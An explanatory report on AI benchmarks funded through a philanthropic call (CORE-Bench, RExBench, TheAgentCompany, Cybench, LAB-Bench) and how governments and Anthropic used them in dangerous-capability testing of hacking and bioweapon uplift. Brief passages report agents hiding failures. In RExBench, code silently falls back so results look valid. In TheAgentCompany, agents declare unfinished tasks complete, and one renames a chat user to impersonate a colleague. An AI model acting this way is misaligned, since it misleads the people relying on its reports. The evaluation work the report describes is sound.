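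Cybench comes closest to the funder's standard of a few hours' work for a typical expert. Its times come from the fastest teams, so a typical expert would probably need a few hours for quite a few of its tasks. Its validity is more doubtful. Coefficient Giving itself later judged that Cybench measures a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability and doesn't directly test whether a model could discover the kind of unknown flaw elite attackers look for.

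LAB-Bench falls well short on difficulty, unless its cloning questions take much longer than the ten-minute minimum. Its thousands of questions make its overall scores precise, but a model's score on the 41 cloning questions, which Rodriques considered the most informative, is no more precise than its score on Cybench.

BountyBench provides a continuous scale by varying how much the agent is told, rather than by giving partial credit. The agent can be given four levels of information: nothing, the general type of weakness, the type plus the title of the bug report, or the whole report. Performance rose with each addition. As agents improve, testers can make the same 40 flaws a harder test by giving less information. Cybench's subtasks are less flexible, because each question also gives the agent a hint about what to do next. An agent that needs those hints may know a good deal about security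 but still be unable to plan an attack by itself.

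## What tests of research, software and office work did they produce?

The call clearly paid for two benchmarks of research and office work. In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) thank Open Philanthropy for a grant, and their last author, Graham Neubig, led the Carnegie Mellon project. In *RExBench*, Edwards, Lee and colleagues (2025) thank Cotra for early advice and acknowledge funding from Good Ventures to Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster, who led the Boston University project.

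The link to Open Philanthropy's funding is weaker for CORE-Bench, a Princeton benchmark. Open Philanthropy funded Arvind Narayanan's group to build a benchmark of AI research and development, and Narayanan is the last author of CORE-Bench. But the paper acknowledges only a Princeton centre and OpenAI for computing support, and many of its tasks come from medicine and social science. The grant may have paid for part of CORE-Bench, for later work on it, or for something else.

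### Reproducing published papers

A study is computationally reproducible if other people can run its code on its data and get the same results. Many studies aren't reproducible, often because the researchers didn't record which software versions they used. In a 2022 challenge, machine-learning researchers completely reproduced only 18 of 28 papers that came with code and data.

Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, tested whether agents could reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. They selected 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science from 5,090 packages of code and data on CodeOcean, a website that stores research code in a form that is easy to run. Each paper has three tasks with the same questions. At the Easy level, the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it. At the Medium level, it has to run the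 code, using a file that installs the necessary software automatically. At the Hard level, it gets the code and written instructions, and has to install the software itself. For one question, the agent has to report a neural network's accuracy at a certain point in its training. For another, it has to report the correlation between two sensor readings on a chart of kitchen air quality. The agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly.

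The best agent was GPT-4o in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. On the 45 papers reserved for testing, it passed 60.0% of the Easy tasks, 57.8% of the Medium tasks and 21.5% of the Hard tasks. Having to run the code, as the Medium tasks required, lowered its score by only about 2 percentage points, but also having to install the software, as the Hard tasks required, lowered it by another 36. Agents often kept trying to install the same library until they reached the spending limit of $4 per task. Raising the limit to $10 increased GPT-4o's score only from 26% to 31% on the papers used for development.

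Changing the scaffold raised GPT-4o's score on the Hard tasks from 6.7% to 21.5%. The new scaffold, CORE-Agent, is the general-purpose AutoGPT with some hints and an automatic check on the format of answers, which took a few days to add.

### How CORE-Bench went from 42% to 95%

Narayanan's group later ran CORE-Bench as part of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which tests many models under the same conditions. In November 2025, Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the Hard tasks in CORE-Agent, below the 51% of an older model, Opus 4.1. Nicholas Carlini, the first author of AutoAdvExBench, then tried Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product, and it scored 78%. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, compares the two scaffolds on four models:

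| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Kapoor wasn't sure why the gap was so large for Opus 4.5. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weak models but hinder strong ones. Claude Code isn't the better scaffold for every model, since Opus 4.1 did worse with it. According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the 78% run also cost less than the two runs that scored 42%, at $87 compared with $153 and $169.

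Carlini also found mistakes in the grading. The Princeton team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall. For three runs with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual formula is

$$\bar{x} \pm 4.30 \, s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx \bar{x} \pm 5.0 \, s.$$

If all three runs give the same number, $s$ is zero and the range shrinks to a single point. An agent could then fail because its answer differed in a distant decimal place. Other questions were ambiguous, and the graders had rejected reasonable readings of them. One task had become impossible because a dataset was no longer at its old web address.

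The team removed the impossible task and accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight others, one of which had presumably passed already. This raised the model's score from 35 out of 45 to 42 out of 44, or 95%. On 3 December 2025, less than fifteen months after the benchmark came out, the team declared it solved.

The corrections seem justified, but they make the improvement look larger than it was. The leaderboard gives a manually corrected score only for the winning run, and earlier agents may have lost points to the same errors. It is fairer to compare the uncorrected score of 78% with the previous record of 51%. Kapoor points out that such errors are hard to notice while agents are weak. When the best agent scored about 20%, grading errors caused few of its failures.

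"Solved" also applies only to fairly easy papers. The team chose papers whose code was known to work and ran in under 45 minutes, and it asked for only a few results from each. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls this a clear selection bias. Doing well on such papers doesn't show that an agent can recognise one whose results don't hold up, which is what a journal editor would most want to know. The Princeton team had kept back a private set of different papers in case scores passed 80%. It now planned to use that set and to test agents on real-world papers at a much larger scale.

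### Extending published research

RExBench, the Boston University project, tests whether agents can go beyond reproducing a paper and carry out a new experiment based on it. It has twelve tasks, mostly about language models. In each, the agent gets the paper, its code and instructions from an expert, and has to change the code to run the new experiment.

One task builds on WinoDict, a study that tested whether language models could learn made-up words from a definition in the prompt. The new experiment instead gives new meanings to real English words. The hypothesis is that this is harder because the old meaning interferes. The agent has to choose words from specified frequency groups, put them in the right grammatical form and generate the new test sentences.

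Experts had already written a working solution to each task. The benchmark's builders run the agent's code on identical hardware and check whether its results match the expert's, so the agent can write the code in any way that produces matching results. Where results vary from run to run, the agent's must fall within two standard deviations of the mean of five expert runs. Two of the twelve extensions come from other published papers, but as far as Edwards and colleagues know, nobody had publicly added any of the twelve to the code that the agents start from. The team also keeps its solutions private, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them.

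The best of the twelve agents in the initial results, Claude 4 Sonnet in a scaffold called OpenHands, succeeded in 33% of its attempts, and in 43% with hints from the experts. Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model reported, later reached 42% without hints and 62% with them. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better.

Success varied widely between tasks. Without hints, Opus 4.5 in OpenHands succeeded on all five attempts at three of the tasks and failed all five at four others. One of those four tasks was to test a vision model on a puzzle about keeping track of objects. The same model succeeded at it every time in a simpler scaffold called aider, though aider did much worse overall (23%).

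To keep the tests manageable, Edwards and colleagues didn't let the agents run Python code. The agents had to submit their changes without trying them, which few human programmers would do. Many of the failures were errors that a single trial run would have revealed, such as looking for a file in the wrong place. The scores are therefore better evidence of how well agents write research code at the first attempt than of how well they could do the whole job.

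A trial run wouldn't have caught every mistake. In OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced code that ran but gave wrong results six times, and the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet did so 24 times, partly because its code crashed less often and only code that runs can give a wrong result. In one task, two agents misused a tool for analysing sentence structure. Their code caught the resulting error and fell back on the original paper's version of the sentence. The program therefore ran normally without doing the new experiment, and a researcher in a hurry could easily have published the result.

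Edwards and colleagues don't consider the tasks extremely challenging for someone with a PhD in the field, and the instructions are much clearer than a supervisor's usual "why don't you try this?" They warn that a high score would be necessary but not sufficient for a reliable research agent.

### Building AI models and replicating studies

The Algorithmic Research Group tested whether agents could build AI models. *ML Research Benchmark*, by the group's founder, Matthew Kenney, came out in October 2024 with seven tasks from recent conference competitions. In one, the agent trains a language model from scratch on about 10 million words, a tiny amount by current standards. In another, it must shrink an existing model to fit on a device with 12 gigabytes of memory without making it much worse. The agent has 24 hours and one graphics processor of a kind common in research, and gets no starter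 code.

The agent is scored on the performance of the model it produces. The funder wanted a continuous scale, and this measure fits because a slightly better model is nearly always possible. It also gives MMLU a new use, since the small models that the agents build are still far from a perfect score on that exam, which the chatbots behind the agents had nearly saturated.

Kenney tested agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The Claude agent did better overall, and both could follow complicated instructions and produce a basic working model. Neither made much progress after that. They struggled with most of the work of research, which is looking at a first result, thinking of a real improvement and trying it.

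The benchmark fits the purpose of both grants connected with Kenney. Good Ventures dates the larger one to August 2024, less than three months before the paper, so the earlier support probably paid for most of the work. It is unclear what the larger grant added.

The Center for Open Science had a broader task. Good Ventures describes its benchmark as a test of how well models can evaluate, replicate and conduct research. Replication is harder than the reproduction that CORE-Bench tests, because it usually means collecting new data to see whether a finding holds up. An agent can rerun a psychologist's analysis in an afternoon, but repeating the experiment takes new participants. The grant's record doesn't name a resulting dataset, but this is little evidence of whether the project succeeded, since such records describe a grant's purpose rather than its results.

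### Who has better research ideas?

According to Longterm Wiki, Tatsunori Hashimoto's grant at Stanford was for a "large-scale experiment" on whether models can come up with ideas for machine-learning research. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) closely matches this description. It describes a year-long study and was published in September 2024, so the work must have begun at about the time the call opened, or a little earlier.

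Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers, mostly PhD students, to write one idea each about prompting, which means changing what one asks a language model to get better results. The researchers chose among seven topics, such as coding or factual accuracy. For each human idea, the team picked an AI idea on the same topic, so neither side could gain by choosing more exciting topics.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the AI ideas. It read summaries of related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, but only about 5% of them, roughly 200, were distinct. The model then compared ideas in pairs, in a tournament like those used in chess, to find the best. For a further set of 49 ideas, the study's first author chose among the AI ideas by hand.

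Good writing can make a weak idea look strong, so the team had a language model rewrite every proposal in the same style. In a small check, experts could then tell AI ideas from human ones only half the time, no better than guessing. For the main review, 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from, giving scores from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. Of these reviewers, 24 had also written ideas, but none reviewed their own.

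The reviewers rated the AI ideas significantly more novel than the human ones. They also seemed to find the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to confirm this.

An idea can look good on paper and still fail, so a follow-up had people carry the ideas out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each received a random idea from a human or the AI and turned it into a finished project, which reviewers then scored. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes from the first scores:

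| | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on every measure. Before anyone tried the ideas, reviewers gave the AI ideas 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the scores were 4.13 and 4.78. That final difference isn't statistically significant, so the follow-up shows that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but not that the human ideas were better. Reviewers' first scores were about right for the human ideas on three of the four measures, but much too high for the AI ideas.

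The study was funded as a benchmark, but it was an experiment that others can't simply rerun on a new model and compare with earlier results. Its scores came from a particular group of reviewers, and a new group might be harsher or more generous. Testing a new model properly would therefore require new reviewers to score the human ideas again for comparison. At the study's rates, the payments to writers and reviewers come to about $27,000, before anyone carries out an idea. A language model would be a much cheaper judge, but Si and colleagues found that models couldn't yet evaluate ideas reliably. Other researchers can still reuse the instructions, the review form and the published scores.

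The design was closer to the randomised trials in Open Philanthropy's companion call than to anything in the benchmark call. The study was still arguably worth the money, because a cheap automatic test of first impressions would have given the wrong answer.

### A simulated company

TheAgentCompany tests ordinary office work. Open Philanthropy described the grant as paying for web-based tasks drawn from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. Neubig's group built an imaginary software company and added personnel and administrative tasks.

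The agent plays a new employee with a computer and access to four internal websites, for code, shared files, project planning and chat. It can message simulated colleagues, whom Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays from written profiles. Xu and colleagues chose the kinds of work from a US government database of occupations, looking for jobs with many workers and high pay and leaving out those with a lot of physical work, such as nursing. Twenty people then spent about 3,000 hours making 175 tasks. Of these, 69 are in software engineering, 29 in human resources, 28 in project management and only 12 in finance, which gives accounting less attention than the grant suggested.

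In one task, the agent manages the end of a "sprint", a short period of planned work on a database project. The table shows the checkpoints and one agent's points:

| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Find the unfinished jobs and move them to the next sprint | 2 of 2 |
| Message the people responsible for them | 1 of 1 |
| Copy the project's code and measure how much of it the automatic tests cover | 1 of 2 |
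| Write a summary report and share it | 0 of 2 |
| Revise the report after comments from a simulated manager | 0 of 1 |

The agent copied the code but failed to run the measurement, and it got no further. It earned 4 of the 8 points. Half of the final score depends on the share of points earned, and the other half on finishing everything:

$$0.5 \times \frac{4}{8} + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.25.$$

An agent with 7 of the 8 points would score 44%, and one with all 8 would score 100%. This is a compromise between proportional credit and all-or-nothing scoring. Some points are very easy to get. In another task, the agent earns one of five points just for opening the right page of the planning website.

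In the latest version of the paper, the best agent was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in OpenHands. It finished 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit, at an average cost of about $4 per task. These two figures also show how far it got when it failed. If $f$ is the average share of points on the unfinished tasks, then

$$39.3 = 30.3 + 0.5 \times 69.7 \times f,$$

so $f$ is about 26%. In other words, most failures weren't near misses. GPT-4o finished 8.6% of the tasks in the same scaffold. These are models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores say little about what agents can do now.

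The agents were better at software engineering than at administration or finance, although most people would find the office tasks easier. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on coding, partly because well-known benchmarks measure it, and that there is plenty of public code to train on, while companies keep their spreadsheets and tax forms private.

The agents made some mistakes that a human employee would be unlikely to make. One agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom to introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, but the agent treated its task as complete and didn't contact her. Another couldn't find the person it needed on the chat system, so it gave a different user that person's name. Agents also got stuck because they couldn't close a welcome message on the file-sharing site.

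The simulated colleagues make the test more realistic than WebArena, where the agent works alone, but they are probably more patient and better informed than real ones. Xu et al. checked all 41 tasks involving simulated colleagues in an early version of the test and found only one run in which a colleague's behaviour had caused a problem. This suggests that the simulated colleagues rarely cause errors, but it doesn't show that they behave like people.

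A bigger weakness is that nobody measured how well or how quickly human professionals do the tasks. The funder wanted at least one task that would take a typical expert a few hours, and without human times it is hard to tell whether any of the 175 tasks qualifies. Xu and colleagues also left out creative work, such as designing a new product, because a program couldn't grade it. They caution against using the scores to predict whether AI will take over a whole job, since the tasks don't cover all the work of any occupation.

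Other researchers used the simulated company as the basis for *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which tests agents given a large set of specialised tools. They chose it because it was closer to real applications than other benchmarks and offered more possible actions.

### Software, data science and making money

It is unclear what two other university projects have released, and neither grant record names a dataset. Karthik Narasimhan's grant at Princeton was for a software-engineering benchmark, according to Good Ventures. Narasimhan co-authored SWE-bench, a widely used test in which models fix real problems reported in open-source software. SWE-bench came out in 2023, before the grant, so the money must have been for something newer. Open Philanthropy funded the Cambridge project for two years to build a data-science benchmark.

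Harmony Intelligence's benchmark of moneymaking is the clearest case of a project that shrank. Open Philanthropy originally listed the grant at $469,625. After the June 2025 revision, Good Ventures lists it at $54,270, which is 88% less. Good Ventures gives no reason for the change. Most likely, the project stopped early and Harmony Intelligence returned the rest of the money or never received it, but the funder may also have agreed to a much smaller project.

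The original figure shows that the funder first planned the moneymaking project as an ordinary one, slightly larger than Straumli's hacking benchmark, though the revised figure makes it look like an afterthought. The revision accounts for about $415,000 of the money missing from the list of grants, leaving roughly $2.5 million unexplained.

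## How did governments and AI developers use the datasets, and for how long?

Governments began using LAB-Bench and Cybench within a few months of their release. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, public bodies that evaluate advanced models, ran pre-deployment tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and on OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Coefficient Giving cites both sets of tests as uses of benchmarks from its 2023 call, and adds that testers have used other tasks privately.

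### Cybench in the joint tests

According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two institutes divided the testing of Claude. The US institute ran Cybench and LAB-Bench. The UK institute ran 47 hacking tasks from its own collection, 32 of them private, and did not publish its biology results.

Every model got ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench tasks. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the flag or had produced 100 messages, each with one command or other tool call. US AISI reported the average success rate of a single attempt ("Pass@1") and the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts ("Pass@10"). Pass@10 suits hacking quite well, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't.

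On Pass@10, the upgraded Claude solved 32.5% of the tasks, and the best of three older models solved 35%. That is a difference of one task, well within the measurement error. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) then repeated the exercise with o1:

| Model | Pass@1, Claude test | Pass@1, o1 test | Pass@10, o1 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | – | 34.5% | 45.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 26.5% | 29.8% | 35.0% |
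| o1-preview | 25.8% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 25.3% | 26.2% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 21.0% | 27.5% |

The upgraded Claude scored 32.5% on Pass@10 in the first test and 35% in the second, although the model and the 40 tasks were the same. Small gaps in this table therefore mean very little.

o1's lead looks more solid. It solved every task that any other model solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of the others managed. It solved one of these in all ten attempts, while the other four models failed it 40 times between them. Compared with the upgraded Claude, o1 solved four more tasks and missed none that Claude had solved. If the two models were equally good and each of those four differences were a coin toss, all four would favour o1 one time in 16. o1 may also have been better than its score suggests. The early version that the institutes received had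 trouble calling tools, and they had to add simple ways for the agent to recover from its errors.

Much of the apparent progress since Cybench's release came from easier test conditions. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% when the Stanford team gave it one attempt of 15 steps. With ten attempts of up to 100 messages, the same model scored 32.5%. The new conditions therefore account for about 15 of the 27.5 points between Stanford's best score and o1's 45%. US AISI found that cutting the limit to 15 messages lowered every agent's score considerably, but cutting it from 100 to 50 lowered the upgraded Claude's score by less than one point.

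The hardest task that any model solved had taken the fastest human team 75 minutes, and no model solved any of the sixteen tasks that had taken longer. In Stanford's unguided tests, the hardest task solved had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes.

### LAB-Bench with tools and without multiple choice

For its main biology results, US AISI used five of LAB-Bench's eight categories and left out the three about finding information. To make the comparison with people fairer, it gave the agents Python and packages for analysing DNA and simulating cloning for the sequence and cloning questions. The human participants had been allowed to skip questions but the models had to answer them all, so US AISI gave the humans the expected score of a random guess on each question they skipped.

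Under these rules, the upgraded Claude did slightly better than human experts on sequences and about as well on tables, but significantly worse on cloning, protocols and figures. o1 matched the experts on tables and fell short on the other four. It also matched them on cloning when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took its most common answer. The public version of LAB-Bench has only 33 cloning questions, so a score of around 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

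US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that models had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, except on questions about how many fragments an enzyme would cut a piece of DNA into, where seeing the options seems to help very little. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379 for the length of a copied stretch of DNA. The multiple-choice format had evidently hidden such mistakes.

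The institutes didn't turn any of these scores into a verdict. Both reports carry a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate for release. On biology, US AISI considered a multiple-choice test informative mainly when it reveals large gaps in a model's knowledge. Once a model reaches the experts' level, testers need to find out whether it helps people carry out real laboratory work. US AISI said it remained uncertain how o1's biological abilities would translate into real-world risk. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) mentions the institutes' tests but does not include the results. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safety decisions at release.)

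### LAB-Bench as a test for ruling out danger

Anthropic gave LAB-Bench a more definite role, using it to help decide which safety precautions a model needed. The company's safety policy has tiers of precautions called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model needs the third tier, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a biological or similar weapon. Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed four LAB-Bench categories (figures, protocols, sequences and cloning) among its biological tests, with a threshold of human-level performance on all four. If a model stayed below that threshold, the company had some reason to think ASL-3 wasn't necessary.

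Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly higher than its predecessor in every category. Anthropic then declared the benchmark saturated for choosing a safety level and stopped treating it as a valid way to rule out the danger.

The model hadn't strictly reached the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, it beat the human experts on cloning and was approaching them on protocols and sequences, but remained worse at interpreting figures. Retiring the test early was still sensible, because Anthropic had run it without search or biology software, and US AISI had already shown that software improves scores on sequences. The gap on figures isn't very reassuring either, since someone trying to make a weapon could read the charts without help.

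| Category | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | o1, December 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | Slightly above experts (with tools) | Approaching experts (with tools) | Approaching experts |
| Cloning | Well below (with tools) | Level, by majority of 20 answers (with tools) | Above |
| Protocols | Well below | Below | Approaching experts |
| Figures | Well below | Below | Below |
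| Tables | About level | About level | Not among the four |

The cloning result needs the most caution, given FutureHouse's own doubts about the human score on those questions.

Anthropic gave up LAB-Bench as a rule-out test about seven months after its release, when FutureHouse's two-year grant wasn't yet half over.

Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 again listed part of the dataset among the biological risk tests. By November, Anthropic had put the questions about figures among the general capability tests for Claude Opus 4.5, alongside tests of mathematics and web browsing. The dataset had first served as evidence about weapons, but these questions were now used to measure how well the model read charts. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the figures test under "multimodal" abilities, meaning the use of images as well as text.

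Scores there continued to rise. Opus 4.6 answered 58.5% of the figure questions correctly without tools, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page of notes on Anthropic's results. Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, answered 79.7%, according to *Section 6*, from the same notes. Anthropic had changed its tools and grading model by then, but it re-ran the older models under the new conditions, so the comparison is fair.

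### Cybench from 17.5% to 100%

Cybench never had much influence on Anthropic's decisions. In February 2025, the company reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 15 of the 34 Cybench tasks it tried, one more than its predecessor, but said it did not consider the results "load-bearing" for its view of the risk. Three months later, Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 each solved 22 of 39 tasks. Anthropic said it included the benchmark because it allowed comparison with other companies' models and covered a range of hacking skills. The company's safety policy set no formal threshold for hacking at any level, so no Cybench score could have triggered a precaution by itself.

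The benchmark was more useful for showing a trend. In a post about Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model solved 76.5% of the challenges in ten attempts, about double Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 35.9%. The model took 38 minutes on one challenge, which involved finding malware in recorded network traffic, then decompiling and decrypting it. Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would have needed at least an hour.

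In February 2026, AI World reports, Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench tasks in 30 attempts, and Anthropic called the benchmark saturated and no longer useful for tracking progress in the model's card. Anthropic still included Cybench in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that month, according to the card's contents list. In April, Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the tasks it tried in each of ten attempts. Anthropic judged that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about leading models and said it was considering whether to keep reporting contest-style results.

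| Model and date | Score | Attempts counted | Tasks | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, August 2024 | 17.5% | 1 | 40 | Stanford |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), November 2024 | 32.5% | Best of 10 | 40 | US AISI |
| o1, December 2024 | 45% | Best of 10 | 40 | US AISI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 44% | Best of several | 34 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 56% | Best of 30 | 39 | Anthropic |
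| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 76.5% | Best of 10 | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 89% | 1 (average) | 35 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 100% | 1 (average) | 35 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100% | 1 (average) | 35 | Anthropic |

The scores for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are the ones Anthropic published with the Mythos results, after it found that its grader had marked some successful submissions as failures. A dash means the post doesn't give the number of tasks.

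Cybench has no human baseline in the usual sense. Each task comes from a contest in which at least one team solved it, so a model can match the best human results only by solving every task. About eighteen months after the benchmark came out, a model solved all the tasks in a 35-task subset of the 40.

Other companies' results are harder to place in this sequence. xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking, from November 2025, scored 39.0% on Cybench, far below Anthropic's models of the same period. Test conditions may account for some of that gap. Google DeepMind has its own capture-the-flag tasks, which TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous AI abilities, lists as an alternative to Cybench.

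CVE-Bench appeared in March 2025, too late to be used in either joint test. Its earliest results, for GPT-4o, are inconsistent, with best scores ranging from 10% to 25% depending on the setting and the source. The benchmark has no human score to compare models against. The corrections in version 2.0 also make it risky to compare newer results with the first ones.

### The scores are not a single series

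It would be easy to draw a line through the Cybench table and read off a rate of progress, but several things changed along the way. The number of attempts matters most. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Unreliable models gain most from extra attempts. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, the task counts as 0.10 of a success on Pass@1, but the model has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 96% chance in thirty.

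The effect of counting the best of ten attempts instead of the average depends on how many tasks a model solves only some of the time. In US AISI's late 2024 tests, this change raised the upgraded Claude's score only from 26.5% to 32.5%, because the model solved most tasks either nearly every time or not at all. The gap can be larger for other models. TakeOverBench gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 55% on Cybench, 21.5 points below the figure that Anthropic reported for ten attempts.

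Even one company's figures for one model can differ. Anthropic's February 2025 card implies a score of 44% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while its later post gives 35.9%. The card covers 34 tasks, and the post's figure would fit 14 successes out of 39. If the tasks missing from the card were hard, omitting them would have raised the score. Anthropic attributes some of its omissions to infrastructure problems, and there is no reason to think it chose the tasks to flatter its models. But on a 40-task benchmark, omitting five tasks can change the score more than switching to a new model does.

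The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, caps how much computing power an agent may use in a test. In a 2026 post, it reported that raising those caps changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the leading models appear to be improving. The Stanford limit of fifteen steps was a fairly severe cap of this kind.

Models still clearly improved on Cybench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed most tasks even with ten attempts, while Mythos Preview solved every task it tried on every attempt. Differences in scaffolds or scoring could not account for that gap.

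### Why full marks are weak evidence

A test can rule out a danger only while models fail it, so LAB-Bench lost that use as scores caught up with the biologists'. It is tempting to conclude that a perfect score must then be evidence of danger, and it is, a little. How much depends on how often harmless models get the same score. Write $D$ for the dangerous ability and $S$ for a perfect score. Bayes' rule gives

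$$\frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(\text{not } D \mid S)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(S \mid \text{not } D)}.$$

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has the ability, and that any model with the ability would get full marks. If only 5% of models without the ability would also get full marks, a perfect score raises the tester's estimate to 69%. If 80% of them would, the estimate rises only to 12%. A perfect Cybench score would have been startling in 2024, but by 2026 people expected it from a good new model.

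Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on Cybench, so those scores alone gave no reason to treat them differently. But they differed greatly in their ability to exploit real software flaws. Anthropic had worked with Mozilla to find security flaws in its Firefox browser, and Opus 4.6 turned those flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic built a formal test from the same flaws, Mythos Preview very reliably picked out the most promising ones and wrote attacks that used them. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking ability.

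The same problem affected comparisons between companies' models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated. This made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks. The difference was clear on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

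### Trials with people

For biology, Anthropic put more weight on experiments that measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model's help than without it. In two trials for the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

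Outside participants scored an average of 24% without Claude and 50% with it. Anthropic's employees scored 27% and 57%. In both groups, scores were about 2.1 times as high with Claude. Anthropic treated the result as reassuring because its analysis had suggested that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. One employee's plan scored 91%, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

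These trials measure whether the model helps a person, which LAB-Bench did not. But they are slow and noisy, and they test only a written plan. A participant who writes a good protocol might still be unable to follow it in a laboratory. Anthropic also based the limits of 2.8 and five times on its own threat model, and it keeps some of its biological thresholds and results secret.

Anthropic, Deloitte and the nonprofit SecureBio also built a 13-part task in which an agent has to work through the acquisition of a dangerous virus. A score below 50% would rule out the need for ASL-3 precautions, and a score above 80% would count as evidence that they were necessary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, so the result was inconclusive. Allowing for such a result is more honest than using a single pass mark, but it meant Anthropic had to rely on its other evidence. The company kept the lower level of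 precautions for this model but warned that there was a substantial chance the next one would need ASL-3.

### Private challenges, simulated networks and real software

To test hacking, developers and governments turned first to private tasks, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. Anthropic commissioned challenges harder and more realistic than the public ones. It graded their difficulty by how long one person would need, whereas Cybench uses the fastest team's time. UK AISI had used private tasks from the start, and they left room for models to improve. In late 2024, the upgraded Claude solved only 36% of the apprentice-level tasks. During 2025, models began to complete tasks that typically require ten or more years of experience, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

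The drawback of private tests is that outsiders can't repeat them and sometimes can't compare their scores. Cybench gave everyone the same 40 problems, but on CyScenarioBench, a newer test of hacking, each developer's scores come from a different set of tasks, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Testers also built cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to move between machines to reach a goal, such as stealing particular files. Three of the ranges in Anthropic's February 2025 card had between 25 and 50 machines each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole all the target data in two of them, using software that handled the low-level steps of the attack. A year later, Mythos Preview completed a simulated corporate network attack that would have taken an expert more than ten hours. It failed on another range, which imitated an industrial control system. None of these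 networks had active defenders.

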